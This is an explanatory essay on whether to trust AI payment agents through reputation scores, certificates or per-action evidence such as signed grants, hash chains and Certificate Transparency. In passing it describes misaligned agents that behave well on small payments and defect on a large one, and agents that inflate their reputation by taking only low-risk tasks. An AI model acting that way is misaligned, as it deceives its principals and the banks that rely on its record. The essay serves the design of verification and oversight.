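# Reputation Scores and Per-Action Evidence as Grounds for Trusting AI Agents

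## What is the difference between trusting an agent and checking its action?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions through tools, accounts or payments as well as answering questions. In the usual design, described by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a large language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step and feeds back the result, and the loop repeats. Someone deciding whether to accept an agent's action can look at the agent's standing, meaning its ratings, track record and certificates, or at evidence about the particular action, such as a signed authorisation or an independent record. Online marketplaces and lenders have relied on standing for decades, while computer security and auditing developed largely around checking.

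Suppose a manufacturer uses a purchasing agent hosted by a software company. Over two years the agent has made 10,000 payments, averaging $20, for postage, parts and subscriptions, and nobody has disputed one. It now sends the manufacturer's bank a request to pay a supplier $40,000. The example is invented, but *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BILL, Visa and Billtrust have launched a live pilot in which agents start and complete payments of approved invoices through suppliers' portals.

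The manufacturer is the *principal*, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The software company is the *operator*, which runs the agent and can change its parts. The bank is the *relying party*, which must decide whether to accept the agent or one of its actions. One organisation can fill two of these roles, for example when a firm runs its own agent.

The agent's *configuration* is the set of parts that determine its behaviour: model, instructions, tools, memory and surrounding code. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) identifies a deployed agent by a longer list, which also includes its credentials, its hosting environment, its accountable owner and the time the configuration was in force. The time matters because an operator can replace the model overnight while the agent keeps its name and its record of 10,000 payments.

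### What the bank can learn

A *reputation score* is a summary of an agent's past conduct or ratings, used to predict its future conduct. The bank learns from this agent's score that something under this name has paid small bills properly for two years. This is useful evidence, because an agent that broke down in ordinary use or paid every junk invoice would probably not have such a record.

But the agent's 10,000 past payments total only $200,000. The new request is a fifth of that total and 2,000 times the agent's usual payment, so none of those payments tested how it handles such a large sum. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The same thing can happen without trickery, since a small firm's purchasing agent mostly gets small purchases.

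A score also sets no limit on how much a buyer can put at risk. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments in open agent markets, argues that buyers who turn a global reputation score directly into a payment decision may therefore risk an arbitrarily large sum.

*Certification* is a statement by an authority that an agent or its operator met some standard when examined. The scheme that Hsu and colleagues propose comes close at its highest level, where an independent assessor runs the tests. At the lowest level, the institution only asserts the claim from its own documents. The claim is deliberately limited to one deployment's reliability at a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated field, for listed classes of action, under listed controls. In one of their examples, a bank's payment-exceptions agent may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but its profile expressly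 prohibits moving funds. A new model version suspends the profile until a retest.

With such a certificate, the bank in the $40,000 case could learn whether supplier payments fell within the tested bounds. It would still have to find out whether anything had changed since the test, and the certificate would contain no information about this invoice.

*Per-action evidence* consists of records or proofs that concern a single action and that a relying party can check without trusting the agent. The most useful item here would be a *grant*, a signed permission that sets out what an agent may do, for whom and until when. The manufacturer's finance manager might sign one that names the supplier, the amount and the invoice. The bank could add its own record that the manufacturer has paid this account before. The bank might then reasonably accept the payment even if the agent has no history, and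 it might reasonably refuse a payment that lacks such evidence even if the agent's history is perfect.

A *receipt* is a signed record of one action, ideally from a party other than the agent. It helps to settle who pays for a mistake but comes too late to stop it, which matters when an agent moves funds, an action Hsu and colleagues class as irreversible. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed a framework that includes assessing each proposed action before it executes. The proposal is not regulatory guidance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

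### Signatures, hashes and hash chains

Most per-action evidence relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is the *digital signature*. The signer has a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching one, the public key. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed or if the signature was made with a different key. If it passes, someone who held the private key signed exactly this message. The message may still be false, and the signer may have stolen the key.

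A *hash* is a short, fixed-length code computed from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With a sound method, nobody can in practice construct another file with the same hash. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls the hash a fingerprint that changes if the file does. The bank can keep an invoice's hash and later detect any change to the invoice without keeping a copy.

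A *hash chain* extends this to a sequence of records. Each entry includes the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers both that hash and the new content. Real hashes are much longer than the invented four-character codes here.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance manager approves $40,000 for invoice 118 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent requests payment of $40,000 for invoice 118 | 7c1e | b40d |
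| 3 | Bank sends $40,000 for invoice 118 | b40d | 29fa |

If someone later changes the amount in entry 1 to $4,000 to make it look as if the agent overspent, the hash of entry 1 becomes e582. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so the mismatch reveals the change. To hide it, the forger has to put e582 into entry 2. That changes the hash of entry 2, so entry 3 has to change too, and the last hash is no longer 29fa. Anyone who recorded 29fa before the change can see that the log is different.

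If nobody outside has recorded the latest hash, a forger who controls the whole log can rebuild all three entries and the chain will look perfect. Signatures on the entries help only to the extent that the forger lacks the keys. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which a separate component signs or refuses each of the agent's calls to outside services and writes the record with a key that the agent does not hold. Every signed call carries the latest hash, so each service that receives one becomes a witness to the log. An administrator can still switch the component off, but doing so leaves a provable gap in the record.

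*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a standard for recording agents' actions. Each entry binds together who acted, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the order of events, so that neither the agent nor its operator can later alter any of them undetected. The standard does not reveal actions that nobody recorded.

### Who, whether permitted, by what software, and whether good

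Whether an agent's payment is "verified" is at least four separate questions, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

A signature, together with a credential or registry that connects the key to a particular agent and principal, identifies who is acting. Hsu and colleagues rightly separate identity from reliability, since a bank can know exactly which agent sent a request without knowing whether that agent is reliable. A reputation score doesn't establish identity, so the bank must first confirm that the agent making the request is the one that earned the score.

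A grant is evidence that an action was permitted if it covers the action's details. In Zhao's invented example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, three separately written records agree: the agent's log lists a grant, the authorisation server logged a person's approval of that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. For another email, sent to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server holds no grant. That confirmation is only the agent's own record of the approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, even though a person may well have clicked "yes".

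Permission can also be far wider than anyone's purpose. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) includes a sample authorisation that lets an agent place up to 20 orders an hour at one shop during the day, each for up to 250,000 USDC (a digital token pegged to the dollar). A $40,000 order for goods that nobody needs would fit within those limits.

*Attestation*, a signed statement, usually from hardware, of which software ran, is used to check whether the stated software produced the action. It matters most to a relying party that depends on a certificate, because the assessor examined one configuration and a different one may have sent the request. Even the software that the assessor tested can make a bad payment after reading a forged invoice.

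Checking whether an action was good is much harder. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) separate following the rules from doing what the user wanted. A system can predict whether a payment will stay under budget and afterwards confirm whether it did. They argue that it can't confirm a match with the user's intent in the same way, because nobody can observe intent directly and later feedback measures only what the user will tolerate. They conclude that a system should report a pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an estimate of fit with intent that is openly uncertain.

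The argument seems right about wishes, but whether a payment is good also depends a good deal on facts, such as whether the goods arrived and whether the account belongs to the supplier. The manufacturer can match the invoice against its purchase order and delivery note, as accounts departments already do. Whether the purchase made sense is still a matter of judgement, and a track record provides evidence about that which a signature doesn't. If the principal was content with ten thousand of an agent's payments, that is some evidence of the agent's sound judgement, at least about $20 purchases.

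The difference matters most with a *misaligned agent*, one that pursues aims its principal would reject, whether or not it hides them. Its request can come from the right agent, under a valid grant, from exactly the attested software. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that cryptographic proofs guarantee "integrity, not alignment". They also see limits in reputation, since an agent can behave well on small transactions and defect on a large one, and the $40,000 request looks the same from the outside whether or not the agent is defecting.

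### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong compared the protocols agents use to interact with each other and sorted the grounds for trust into six types. The right-hand column shows how each type applies to the bank's decision.

| Basis | What the relying party depends on | In the $40,000 case |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Checkable credentials, usually from a third party | An assessor's certificate for the agent |
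| Claim | The agent's description of itself | A profile that lists invoice payment as a skill |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of an action or state | An attestation of the software that sent the request |
| Stake | Collateral that is lost on misconduct | A bond from the software company |
| Reputation | Ratings and history | The 10,000 clean payments |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | A $500 cap in the bank's own system |

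Brief, claim and reputation all concern the agent's standing, and claim is by far the weakest because nobody has checked it. Most per-action evidence falls under proof. The finance manager's grant belongs partly to each group, as Hu and Rong put the signed mandates of one payment protocol, AP2, under both brief and proof. The subject of the signed statement is what matters to the bank. The same cryptography may be used to sign "this agent passed our tests", which is evidence of standing, and "pay invoice 118", which is evidence about an action.

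Stake and constraint belong to neither approach. A bond gives the operator a reason to prevent misconduct and can compensate the victim afterwards. A cap limits the loss whatever the agent is like, but it also blocks a legitimate $40,000 payment.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is sufficient. They recommend relying on proof and stake for high-impact actions, and using reputation to rank the eligible agents but never to replace the proofs. Their recommendation comes from an analysis of designs and known attacks, not from an experiment. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, already provides for both reputation and independent validation, with security in proportion to the value at risk, for tasks ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis.

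### Reputation is public, trust is a decision

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, a private threshold that the delegator (whoever hands over the task) sets for the context. They also describe trust as a degree of belief that the agent will carry out the task as intended. The two descriptions are consistent if this belief has to exceed the threshold. Two banks could then read the same history of 10,000 payments correctly and still decide differently because they set different thresholds. A single bank's threshold may also vary, so that the same reputation gives it more than enough confidence for a $20 payment but too little for a $40,000 one.

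A relying party can therefore rely on another party's records more safely than on its conclusions. Suppose the software company attaches a score to the request, stating 97% confidence that this payment matches what the manufacturer wants. Bhatia and Neuman argue that, across a company boundary, a bare number like this is worse than none if the recipient naively trusts it. The sender keeps the conversation and the weighing that produced the 97%, and sharing them could expose private logs. A bank with no score at least knows that it has to make its own judgement. Bhatia and Neuman advise that a system that cannot assess such a number independently should refuse to act on it.

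## When does a track record or credit score predict conduct?

A bank can assess an agent's score only if it knows which events went into the score and how they became a number. The simplest methods count good and bad outcomes. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turned such counts into an estimate of how often a trader will behave well in future. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the expected reliability is

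(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula works as if every trader began with one good and one bad outcome, so a newcomer starts at 1/2. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. The manufacturer's purchasing agent, with 10,000 undisputed payments, gets 10,001/10,002, which implies a failure rate of about 0.01%, or an expected loss of $4 on a $40,000 payment. The name refers to the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible reliability is given the counts. The curve is wide after eight outcomes and very narrow after 10,000.

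This basic version gives a payment from two years ago the same weight as yesterday's, and a $20 payment the same weight as a $40,000 one. Jøsang and Ismail address both problems. They reduce the weight of old conduct by multiplying the running totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new rating arrives. With a factor of 0.99, the total of good outcomes cannot exceed 100, so even an agent with a perfect record scores below 101/102, or about 99%. The score now reacts quickly if the agent changes, but the expected loss on the $40,000 payment has risen from $4 to almost $400.

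The other remedy is to weight outcomes by value. If a $40,000 payment counts as one full outcome, a $20 payment counts as 1/2,000 of one, and the agent's whole history amounts to five good outcomes. Its score is then 6/7, or 86%. The missing 14% comes entirely from the imaginary bad outcome that every trader starts with, so it isn't a real failure rate, but it does reflect how little the record contains about payments of this size. The same two years of conduct can score 99.99%, 99% or 86%, depending on how the score was designed, and a bank that receives only the score can't tell which design choices were made.

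Raters can also lie. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and withdrew just before paying.

### Weighting the raters

One defence against mutual praise is to give more weight to raters who have good standing themselves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina built a system on this idea in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from each other and some supply fakes.

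Each user subtracts the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones for every other user, replaces negative results with zero, and scales the results to add up to 1. Giving more ratings therefore doesn't give a user more trust to hand out. In each round, the algorithm multiplies each rater's current score by the share of trust that the rater gives a user, and adds up the results to get that user's new score. It repeats this until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 users.

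In an invented network of four users, Ann gives three quarters of her trust to Ben and a quarter to Carl, who once sent her a good file. Ben gives all of his to Ann. Carl and Dora are accomplices and give all of theirs to each other. Trust passes from Ann to Carl and never comes back, so after enough rounds the two accomplices hold all of it. To prevent this, EigenTrust reserves a fixed fraction of the trust in every round for a few users whom the designers trust from the start, such as the network's founders. If Ann is the only such user and the fraction is one half, the scores settle at about 62% for Ann, 23% for Ben, 10% for Carl and 5% for Dora. If Carl had never sent Ann a good file, he and Dora would have ended with nothing, however highly they rated each other.

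In simulations where 40% of users were malicious and colluding, about 87% of downloads were fakes without the reputation system and about 10% with it. Honest users' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%. When malicious users sent genuine files half the time, fakes made up 28% of downloads, even though a smaller share of users was malicious. The system also depends on its founders being honest, since a single dishonest one can pass trust to a ring of accomplices.

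EigenTrust has two limits when applied to payments. Its scores are shares of a total, so they rank users without estimating how often anyone fails, and a bank can't use them to calculate the expected loss on a $40,000 payment. Kamvar and colleagues also say that their method doesn't deal with a user who sends a virus once in every hundred requests. A user who sends ninety-nine good files and one bad one gets an excellent rating, which is acceptable if the bad file is a broken song but not if it wipes a hard disk.

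### What 10,000 clean payments can prove

When a record contains no failures at all, the bank can skip the rating formula and ask how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Suppose the agent fails on each payment with the same probability p, independently of all the others. The chance of n payments in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

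(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Comparable payments, none failed | Upper limit on failure rate | Highest expected loss on $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $10,400 |
| 100 | 3% | $1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $120 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $12 |

The row for ten payments uses the exact equation because the approximation is poor there. The last row assumes that a failure loses the entire $40,000. The $4 from the Beta formula was a best estimate, and the $12 is a cautious one.

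If the last row applies, the bank has a very good case for relying on reputation. Phoning the manufacturer's finance manager might well cost more than $12 in staff time, so it would make sense for the bank to pay without further checks.

The row applies only if the next case resembles the past ones in everything that affects failure. The bank has to judge which earlier payments are comparable, because no formula can decide that. If it counts only payments of roughly this size, then n is zero and the equation puts no limit on p. Had the agent made 50 clean payments of about $40,000, the limit would be about 6%, which is an expected loss of up to $2,400. So 50 comparable payments are much stronger evidence than 10,000 that aren't comparable, but they still leave a risk that most banks would want to reduce. The limit also doesn't apply to an agent that deliberately behaves differently when the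 stakes are high.

The actions in a track record may also not be independent trials. If the agent's mistakes come from misreading one supplier's invoice format, then 10,000 payments to three suppliers are closer to three trials than to 10,000.

Payments can also go wrong without being disputed, because few firms will spend an hour chasing $20. If customers dispute only one bad payment in ten, a record of 10,000 payments without a dispute supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of bad payments instead of 0.03%, and the $12 becomes $120.

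*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists the assumptions that reputation systems usually leave unstated: the rated party persists over time, observers can attribute outcomes to it, its past conduct predicts its future conduct at least within some range of conditions, and a bad reputation harms it. The paper treats the last as the most important. That assumption matters a great deal for deterrence, but the 3/n limit doesn't need it. A bank can predict how often a machine with a constant failure rate will fail, whether or not a bad reputation could harm the machine. The paper also describes the Beta system as assuming that conduct never changes. This is true of the basic formula but overlooks the forgetting factor, which Jøsang and Ismail added because conduct does change.

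### Ratings in online markets

Human markets provide decades of evidence on whether reputation systems work. In the best-known experiment, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. The dealer made up 200 matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities with no history. The two lots went on sale in different weeks so that buyers wouldn't notice the match. He packed and shipped everything with the same care.

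In the 198 usable pairs, the established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new identities sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established identity 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The result was only just statistically significant, and some of the premium may have come from old customers who recognised the dealer's name.

The experiment measured what buyers will pay for a reputation. It couldn't show that a reputation predicts conduct, since the same man provided the same service under all eight identities. The premium buyers pay for a good reputation does give sellers a reason to behave well, because cheating puts that premium at risk. Resnick and colleagues also cite laboratory games in which players became more trustworthy when others could see their past play, though less than when they dealt with the same partner repeatedly.

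A footnote in the same paper gives problem rates for eBay sales from one day in 1999. Sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record had a problem in 0.71% of sales (21 of 2,948), while similar sellers with exactly one earlier complaint had a problem in 2.50% (7 of 280), more than three times the rate. Buyers seem to have missed this difference. When the researchers planted one or two complaints on some of the new identities, they found no effect on prices in 35 further pairs, perhaps because eBay's listings showed only a net score and few buyers clicked through to the details.

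According to the footnote, sellers with more than 500 positive ratings and unblemished records had no problems in 352 sales. By the 3/n rule, that puts their problem rate below about 0.9%. That is low enough for people buying postcards, but a bank would hardly accept it on $40,000 payments, because the expected loss could be as high as about $340 per payment.

Hui, Klein and Stahl make a stronger case for ratings in *Learning from Online Ratings* (2023). In their model, each seller is of either high or low quality, and buyers are more likely to report a good experience than a bad one. They fitted the model to eBay's records of sellers who started in March 2011 and to a survey of online shoppers. In their simulations, 25 transactions (about 17 ratings) were enough to identify a seller's quality correctly more than 95% of the time, despite this reporting bias.

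This is consistent with the 3/n limit, because telling two quite different kinds of seller apart takes far fewer observations than proving that failures are very rare. After 25 transactions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 11%. Someone choosing a postcard dealer mostly needs to tell sellers apart, but the bank needs to know that failures are very rare. The bank also can't assume that an agent's quality stays fixed, as the model does for sellers.

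### Why ratings drift upwards

Even an honest rating can't separate good performers from bad ones if everyone gets the top mark. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that the share of workers who received a perfect five stars in a large online market for freelance work grew from 33% to 85% over six years.

To check whether the work had simply improved, the researchers compared the stars with the written comments that came with them. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict stars from the text of early comments, then applied it to later comments. By this estimate, more than half of the rise in ratings came from laxer standards. In the published version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found rising ratings in five marketplaces. They say, more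 cautiously, that much of the increase in the one marketplace they could study closely was inflation.

Employers were more candid when they thought that their ratings had no consequences. The platform asked them for a private rating as well as a public one, and 28% of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again gave four or more stars in public. After ten months the platform began to publish the private ratings, which immediately began to rise, while the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation can't explain much of this, because the ratings were published in batches and workers could rarely tell who had given which. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to harm a worker's prospects. The effect also reinforces itself, because once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating hurts a worker's prospects and employers become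 reluctant to give even four.

Ratings of AI agents may be less inflated, since few people will feel guilty about giving software a bad mark. Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings of products and restaurants are more spread out than ratings of individuals because they are less inflated. But an agent's operator can still complain or withhold cooperation, and raters may sympathize with a small firm that has one good product as much as with a freelancer.

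### How a credit score differs from a rating

A credit score predicts a definite event, and the lender later finds out whether it happened, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to criticise. To build a score, a lender takes loans from past years, collects what it knew about each borrower at the time, and marks the loans that went bad. For example, *Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) counts a mortgage as bad if within 24 months the borrower fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt or faced foreclosure, or if the lender wrote the loan off. The traditional method, logistic regression, estimates how much each fact about a borrower multiplies the odds of default. Lenders can convert these multipliers into a scorecard, a table of points that a clerk could add up.

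In an invented scorecard, a borrower with a clean file has 1 to 60 odds of defaulting. A missed payment in the past year triples the odds to 1 to 20, and a credit card close to its limit doubles them to 1 to 10. About 9% of borrowers with both problems, or one in eleven, should default. A single default wouldn't prove anything about the scorecard, but a lender with 11,000 of these borrowers would expect 1,000 defaults, and 2,000 would prove the scorecard badly wrong.

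This approach can handle the jump from small sums to large ones, which the 3/n limit cannot. A lender can make a useful prediction about a person's first mortgage because it has seen many other people move from credit cards to mortgages. The bank with the $40,000 request would need similar data on thousands of agents that made a large payment after a long history of small ones, including how each large payment turned out.

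### How default models failed

Even with this kind of data, a score can predict poorly when the people using it change their behaviour. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examined subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued in the United States between 1997 and 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors instead of keeping them.

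A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to learn things that no database records, such as whether the borrower is about to lose a job. An investor who buys the loan can't verify such impressions and won't pay for them, so lenders stopped collecting them. As they did, the share of the variation in interest rates explained by credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value rose from 3% in 1997 to almost 50% in 2006.

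The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of their loans, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted too few defaults, and the gap widened as loan sales grew. The errors were largest where a lender's private knowledge had mattered most, among borrowers with low scores, large loans relative to the value of the house, or little paperwork. A model fitted to earlier loans and tested on loans from 1999 and 2000 had errors that averaged about zero, so the method was sound. Falling house prices explain part of the later failure, but about half of the error remained after the researchers allowed for them and kept refitting the model to newer loans.

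A borrower with a score of 600 was a worse risk in 2006 than in 1998, because lenders had stopped turning away borrowers whose problems didn't show up in the score. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) add that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when other facts suggested the borrower was riskier.

Kiefer and Mayock doubt that loan sales alone explain why credit models lose accuracy. With data on mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, they found that both logistic regression and machine-learning models quickly lost accuracy on loans from other years, even after 2008, when the market that Rajan and colleagues had studied had almost disappeared. They attribute this to changes in the economy, which shift the link between what a lender knows about a borrower and what later happens to that borrower. Training on a mix of good and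 bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but hardly helped the machine-learning models.

The two explanations are compatible, and both give reason to doubt agent scores. The economy that an agent works in will change, and so will its operator's incentives. If banks announced that they would accept large payments from any agent with 1,000 clean small ones, operators would soon produce agents with that record. The record would then no longer be a sign of the care that used to produce it. Lenders at least find out when their models fail, because they keep observing defaults.

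### Outcome data and the right to correct a record

Credit records also contain mistakes, such as another person's debt. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers see their file and dispute an entry free of charge. The credit bureau must then investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. If the dispute isn't settled, the consumer can add a short statement to the file. A lender that refuses credit because of a report must say so and name the bureau that supplied it. The right to dispute covers the facts in the record but not the scoring formula, so a borrower can get a wrongly reported missed payment removed but can't demand that real ones count for less.

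The Act protects individuals, so a software company whose purchasing agent has a bad score gets no such rights and would have to rely on its contracts or on whatever procedure the rating service offers.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes one such service, Cairn, which lets AI agents rate each other and the tools and data sources they use. Cairn uses a version of the Beta formula in which old ratings lose half their weight every three days, and it pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5. If the purchasing agent had made its 10,000 payments at a steady rate of about 14 a day and earned a perfect rating for each, Cairn would give it a score of about 0.96. After two idle weeks, the score would be down to about 0.62. Discounting old ratings this quickly protects users against an agent that has changed, but it discards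 most of the evidence in a long record.

In simulations, where the researchers knew how often each agent really succeeded, Cairn's scores for unreliable agents were off by 0.017 on average, as long as most raters were honest. The simulations also reproduced a problem lenders have, which is that they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. When agents worked only with others that already had decent scores, low-rated agents got no more work and so no more ratings. Cairn's ability to identify liars, on a scale from 0 to 1, was then 0.07, compared with 1.00 when work was assigned randomly.

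Outside the simulations, the service has no equivalent of a lender's default data. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A second model's ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the first's. That suggests the ratings are consistent, but both models could make the same mistakes, and nobody checked whether people who relied on a highly rated agent were harmed. A payments business could get better evidence from disputes, refunds and reversed transfers, which are real outcomes, at least for the errors that customers notice.

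Cairn keeps the individual ratings and lets users read the reasons behind them, so an operator could find the entry that damaged its agent, but Chard and colleagues describe no procedure for disputing it. This matters somewhat less because a false rating loses three quarters of its weight within six days, but a true report of a stolen payment loses weight just as fast.

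## What does a certificate prove about its holder?

Unlike a score, which summarises past conduct, a certificate reports the result of an examination, so its worth depends on what the examiner checked and when. People rely most often on website certificates, usually without noticing.

When a shop sets up a website, its software creates a private key and a public key and sends the public one to a *certificate authority*, an organisation that vouches for the owners of web addresses. The authority tests whether the applicant controls the domain name (such as shop.example), typically by asking the applicant to put a random code on the site or in the domain's public records. If the code appears, the authority issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that this public key belongs to shop.example until a certain date.

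A visitor's browser comes with a list of authorities that its maker trusts. The browser checks that the certificate's signature leads back to one of them, that the name matches the site's, that the certificate hasn't expired and that the server holds the private key. The visitor then has an encrypted connection to whoever controls shop.example.

This procedure doesn't check whether the shop is honest. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier. A fraudster registers a domain name that resembles the supplier's and gets a valid certificate for it, because the fraudster controls that name. Authorities also check the applicant's legal identity for some certificates, but few agent services use them, and a dishonest company can pass an identity check too.

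### The attack on DigiNotar

In 2011, browsers accepted a certificate for any domain from any authority on their lists. A small Dutch authority called DigiNotar could therefore issue certificates for Google's websites without Google's knowledge.

DigiNotar hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate the break-in. According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), an intruder broke into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July. According to the dates in Fox-IT's *Interim Report*, DigiNotar had revoked 332 false certificates by 27 July, and it believed it had contained the attack. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which someone posted online on 28 August. By then, attackers had been using that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from about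 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, but nobody knows the full number. The intruder had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's issuing servers, which also held the logs. Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so the absence of a suspicious entry did not prove that no other false certificates had been issued. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting any DigiNotar certificates, as CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* recounts, and the company went bankrupt in September.

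DigiNotar itself had held a certificate, issued after PricewaterhouseCoopers audited its management system and confirmed that it met European standards for issuing certificates. After the attack, someone on Mozilla's security mailing list asked whether DigiNotar had had a current audit at the time. Wilson (2011), who kept Mozilla's spreadsheet of accepted authorities, pointed to a certificate under these standards. Browser makers had relied on DigiNotar's standing, which rested partly on an auditor's opinion, and nobody outside the company could see what it had signed.

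### A public log of certificates

Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency to make every certificate visible. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* is a later specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. In outline, the system works like this:

1. The authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which several organisations run.
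2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
3. The visitor's browser checks the timestamps along with the certificate. Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack them.
4. The log's operator adds the certificate and signs a new *root*, a hash that depends on every entry in the log.
5. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, search the new entries for certificates that the owners never requested.
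6. Anyone who has a signed timestamp can demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't supply it, that is evidence of misconduct.

The proof uses a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. Suppose a log contains eight certificates with the hashes H1 to H8. The operator hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, H3 and H4 to get H34, and so on. It combines the four results into H1234 and H5678, and those two into the root. To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, it supplies only H4, H12 and H5678. The person checking can compute everything else:

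| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certificate 3 | H3 |
| 2 | H3 and H4 | H34 |
| 3 | H12 and H34 | H1234 |
| 4 | H1234 and H5678 | Root |

If the result matches the signed root, certificate 3 is in the log, because nobody can in practice find a different certificate that leads to the same root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes. With a simple hash chain, proving that the first of a billion entries belongs to the log would involve every entry after it. A proof similar to the one for certificate 3 shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

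The browser still relies on the authority's standing when it opens the page, but each certificate now leaves evidence that the domain's owner can check. If browsers had required this evidence in 2011, Google could probably have found the false certificate for its websites within days.

Certificate Transparency doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and attackers can use that certificate until someone notices. A small firm that never searches the logs may not notice. The browser doesn't wait for the proof of inclusion, because that would slow down every page. Laurie also warns in *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)* that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. A dishonest operator could show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else. Both versions would pass the proofs, so nobody would detect the deception until somebody compared the roots.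 The fraudster with the look-alike name has less to fear because that certificate is genuine, although a watchful supplier might spot the name in the log.

Even a correct certificate can become outdated if the domain name changes hands or a thief copies the private key. Authorities can revoke it, but not every browser checks for revocation. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, therefore voted to shorten certificate lifetimes. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The time for which an authority may reuse a domain name check will eventually fall from 398 days to 10. The check behind a certificate could be up to 796 days old when the certificate expired under the old limits, but can be at most 57 days old under the final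 ones.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

A web certificate covers a narrow claim that an authority can test, but good conduct is harder to certify. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations such as TRUSTe to show that they handled visitors' data responsibly. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with such a seal were more trustworthy than sites without one.

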